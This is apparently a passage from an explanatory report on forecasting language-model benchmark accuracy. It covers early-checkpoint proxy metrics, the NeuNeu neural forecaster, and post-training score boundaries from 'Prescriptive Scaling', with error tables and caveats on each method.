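Once a run has begun, a forecaster can use the model's own early results. In the proxy metrics study, the researchers fitted curves to OLMo-3-7B checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and used them to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. They compared the proxy metrics with loss on web pages and with compute. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

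| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on web pages | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metrics had less than half the average error of the other predictors but were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. The researchers chose a metric for each benchmark using only the early checkpoints, as a real forecaster would have to. All the results come from one model, so they don't show whether the same curves would hold for a larger one.

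The comparison also seems to test only the curve from each predictor to accuracy. A forecaster would have to predict the proxy metric's value at the end of training as well. The researchers tested that prediction separately on six harder benchmarks, over about a fourfold increase in training. The average error was 3% of the metric's range during training.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, from January 2026, replaces fitted formulas with a neural network called NeuNeu. Its inputs are the accuracies a model has reached so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities that the model's latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The individual probabilities preserve differences between models that an average would hide.

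The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, each with results on 66 tasks. They gave it the first 20% of other runs and had it forecast accuracy over the remaining 80%. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve fitted to each task, even though the curve had the true loss at every later checkpoint. All of the curve's error therefore came from converting loss to a score.

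The logistic curve was also at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted one curve per task to runs on 24 datasets, then applied it to runs that sometimes used different data or architectures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data shifts the relationship between general loss and task loss. NeuNeu could adjust to such a shift because it was given the new run's early accuracies. A logistic curve adjusted to the same early results would have been a fairer comparison.

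Without token probabilities as input, NeuNeu kept about 90% of its improvement over the logistic curve, which came from the early accuracies and the more flexible model. The token probabilities added the other 10%, or about 0.16 percentage points. Giving the network average probabilities instead was no better than giving it none.

NeuNeu also worked outside the conditions of its training, forecasting scores for larger Pythia models and for a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers. On 13 tasks withheld from its training, it was more accurate than logistic curves fitted to those same tasks. Its forecasts include a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the range did so 77.6% of the time. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would end with a higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. All the tasks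 had a fixed set of answers, so the results may not extend to tasks that require written solutions or programs.

Like Li and Liu's corrected loss forecasts, these methods can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start it. Completing the first 20% of a very expensive run may cost far more than training a scaling ladder. The methods are even less useful for predicting when a capability will arrive, because training of the relevant model may not start for years.

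### The effect of post-training

Most released models go through post-training, which includes training to follow instructions and reinforcement learning on problems. So a forecast that stops at the end of pretraining predicts the score of a model few people will use.

*Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026) studies the best scores that developers reach after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. It draws on about 5,000 models with existing results and more than 2,000 that the researchers evaluated themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that about 98% of models should fall below:

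boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

They fitted the curve using a penalty that is 49 times as large when the curve is too low as when it is too high by the same amount. As a result, about 2% of the models lie above the curve. A curve through the highest scores would depend too much on a few unusual models.

The researchers divided the models into four periods by date, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked how many models from the next period exceeded it. The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's training compute.

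| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Stability from one period to the next |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult BIG-Bench tasks) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Somewhat less stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Rising |

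"Stable" means that the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A boundary that is far too high still passes this test, because 100% of models fall below it. The researchers therefore also used a measure that penalizes the distance between the scores and the curve, and it also stayed steady on the four stable benchmarks.

They compared the periods only at levels of compute that both covered. The results therefore support using today's boundary for next year's models trained with similar compute, but provide little evidence about models trained with much more. The boundary also reflects what the most successful developers achieved, so an average developer should expect a lower score.

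On competition mathematics, later models exceeded the earlier boundary more often than expected. The researchers also fitted the boundary to model size and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures overstate the effect of post-training, because newer models of the same size may have trained on more tokens or better data. They still show that a score curve for mathematics can quickly go out of date.

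Test questions that leak into training data could also raise scores over time. The researchers looked for this effect by comparing results on the 2025 AIME exam with those on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Among 90 models, those released after the exam did not do significantly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted. This is some evidence against a large effect on AIME, but it doesn't test MATH Level 5 directly.

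How much post-training matters depends on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, models already scored close to the boundary before post-training, so a pretraining forecast may be a good guide to the released model's score. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, they scored far below it, so a forecast fitted only to pretrained models can accurately predict the next pretrained model's score and still be much too low for the released version.

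The forecaster could instead fit the score curve to post-trained models, but a curve fitted to models that use last year's post-training methods will predict scores that are too low if the methods improve. For example, predicting that models will score 54% on a mathematics benchmark once pretraining compute reaches 10²⁴ FLOPs assumes that nobody finds a way to reach the same score with less pretraining. Predicting a date for benchmarks like this one requires a separate forecast of progress in post-training, which can't be derived from pretraining loss or compute.
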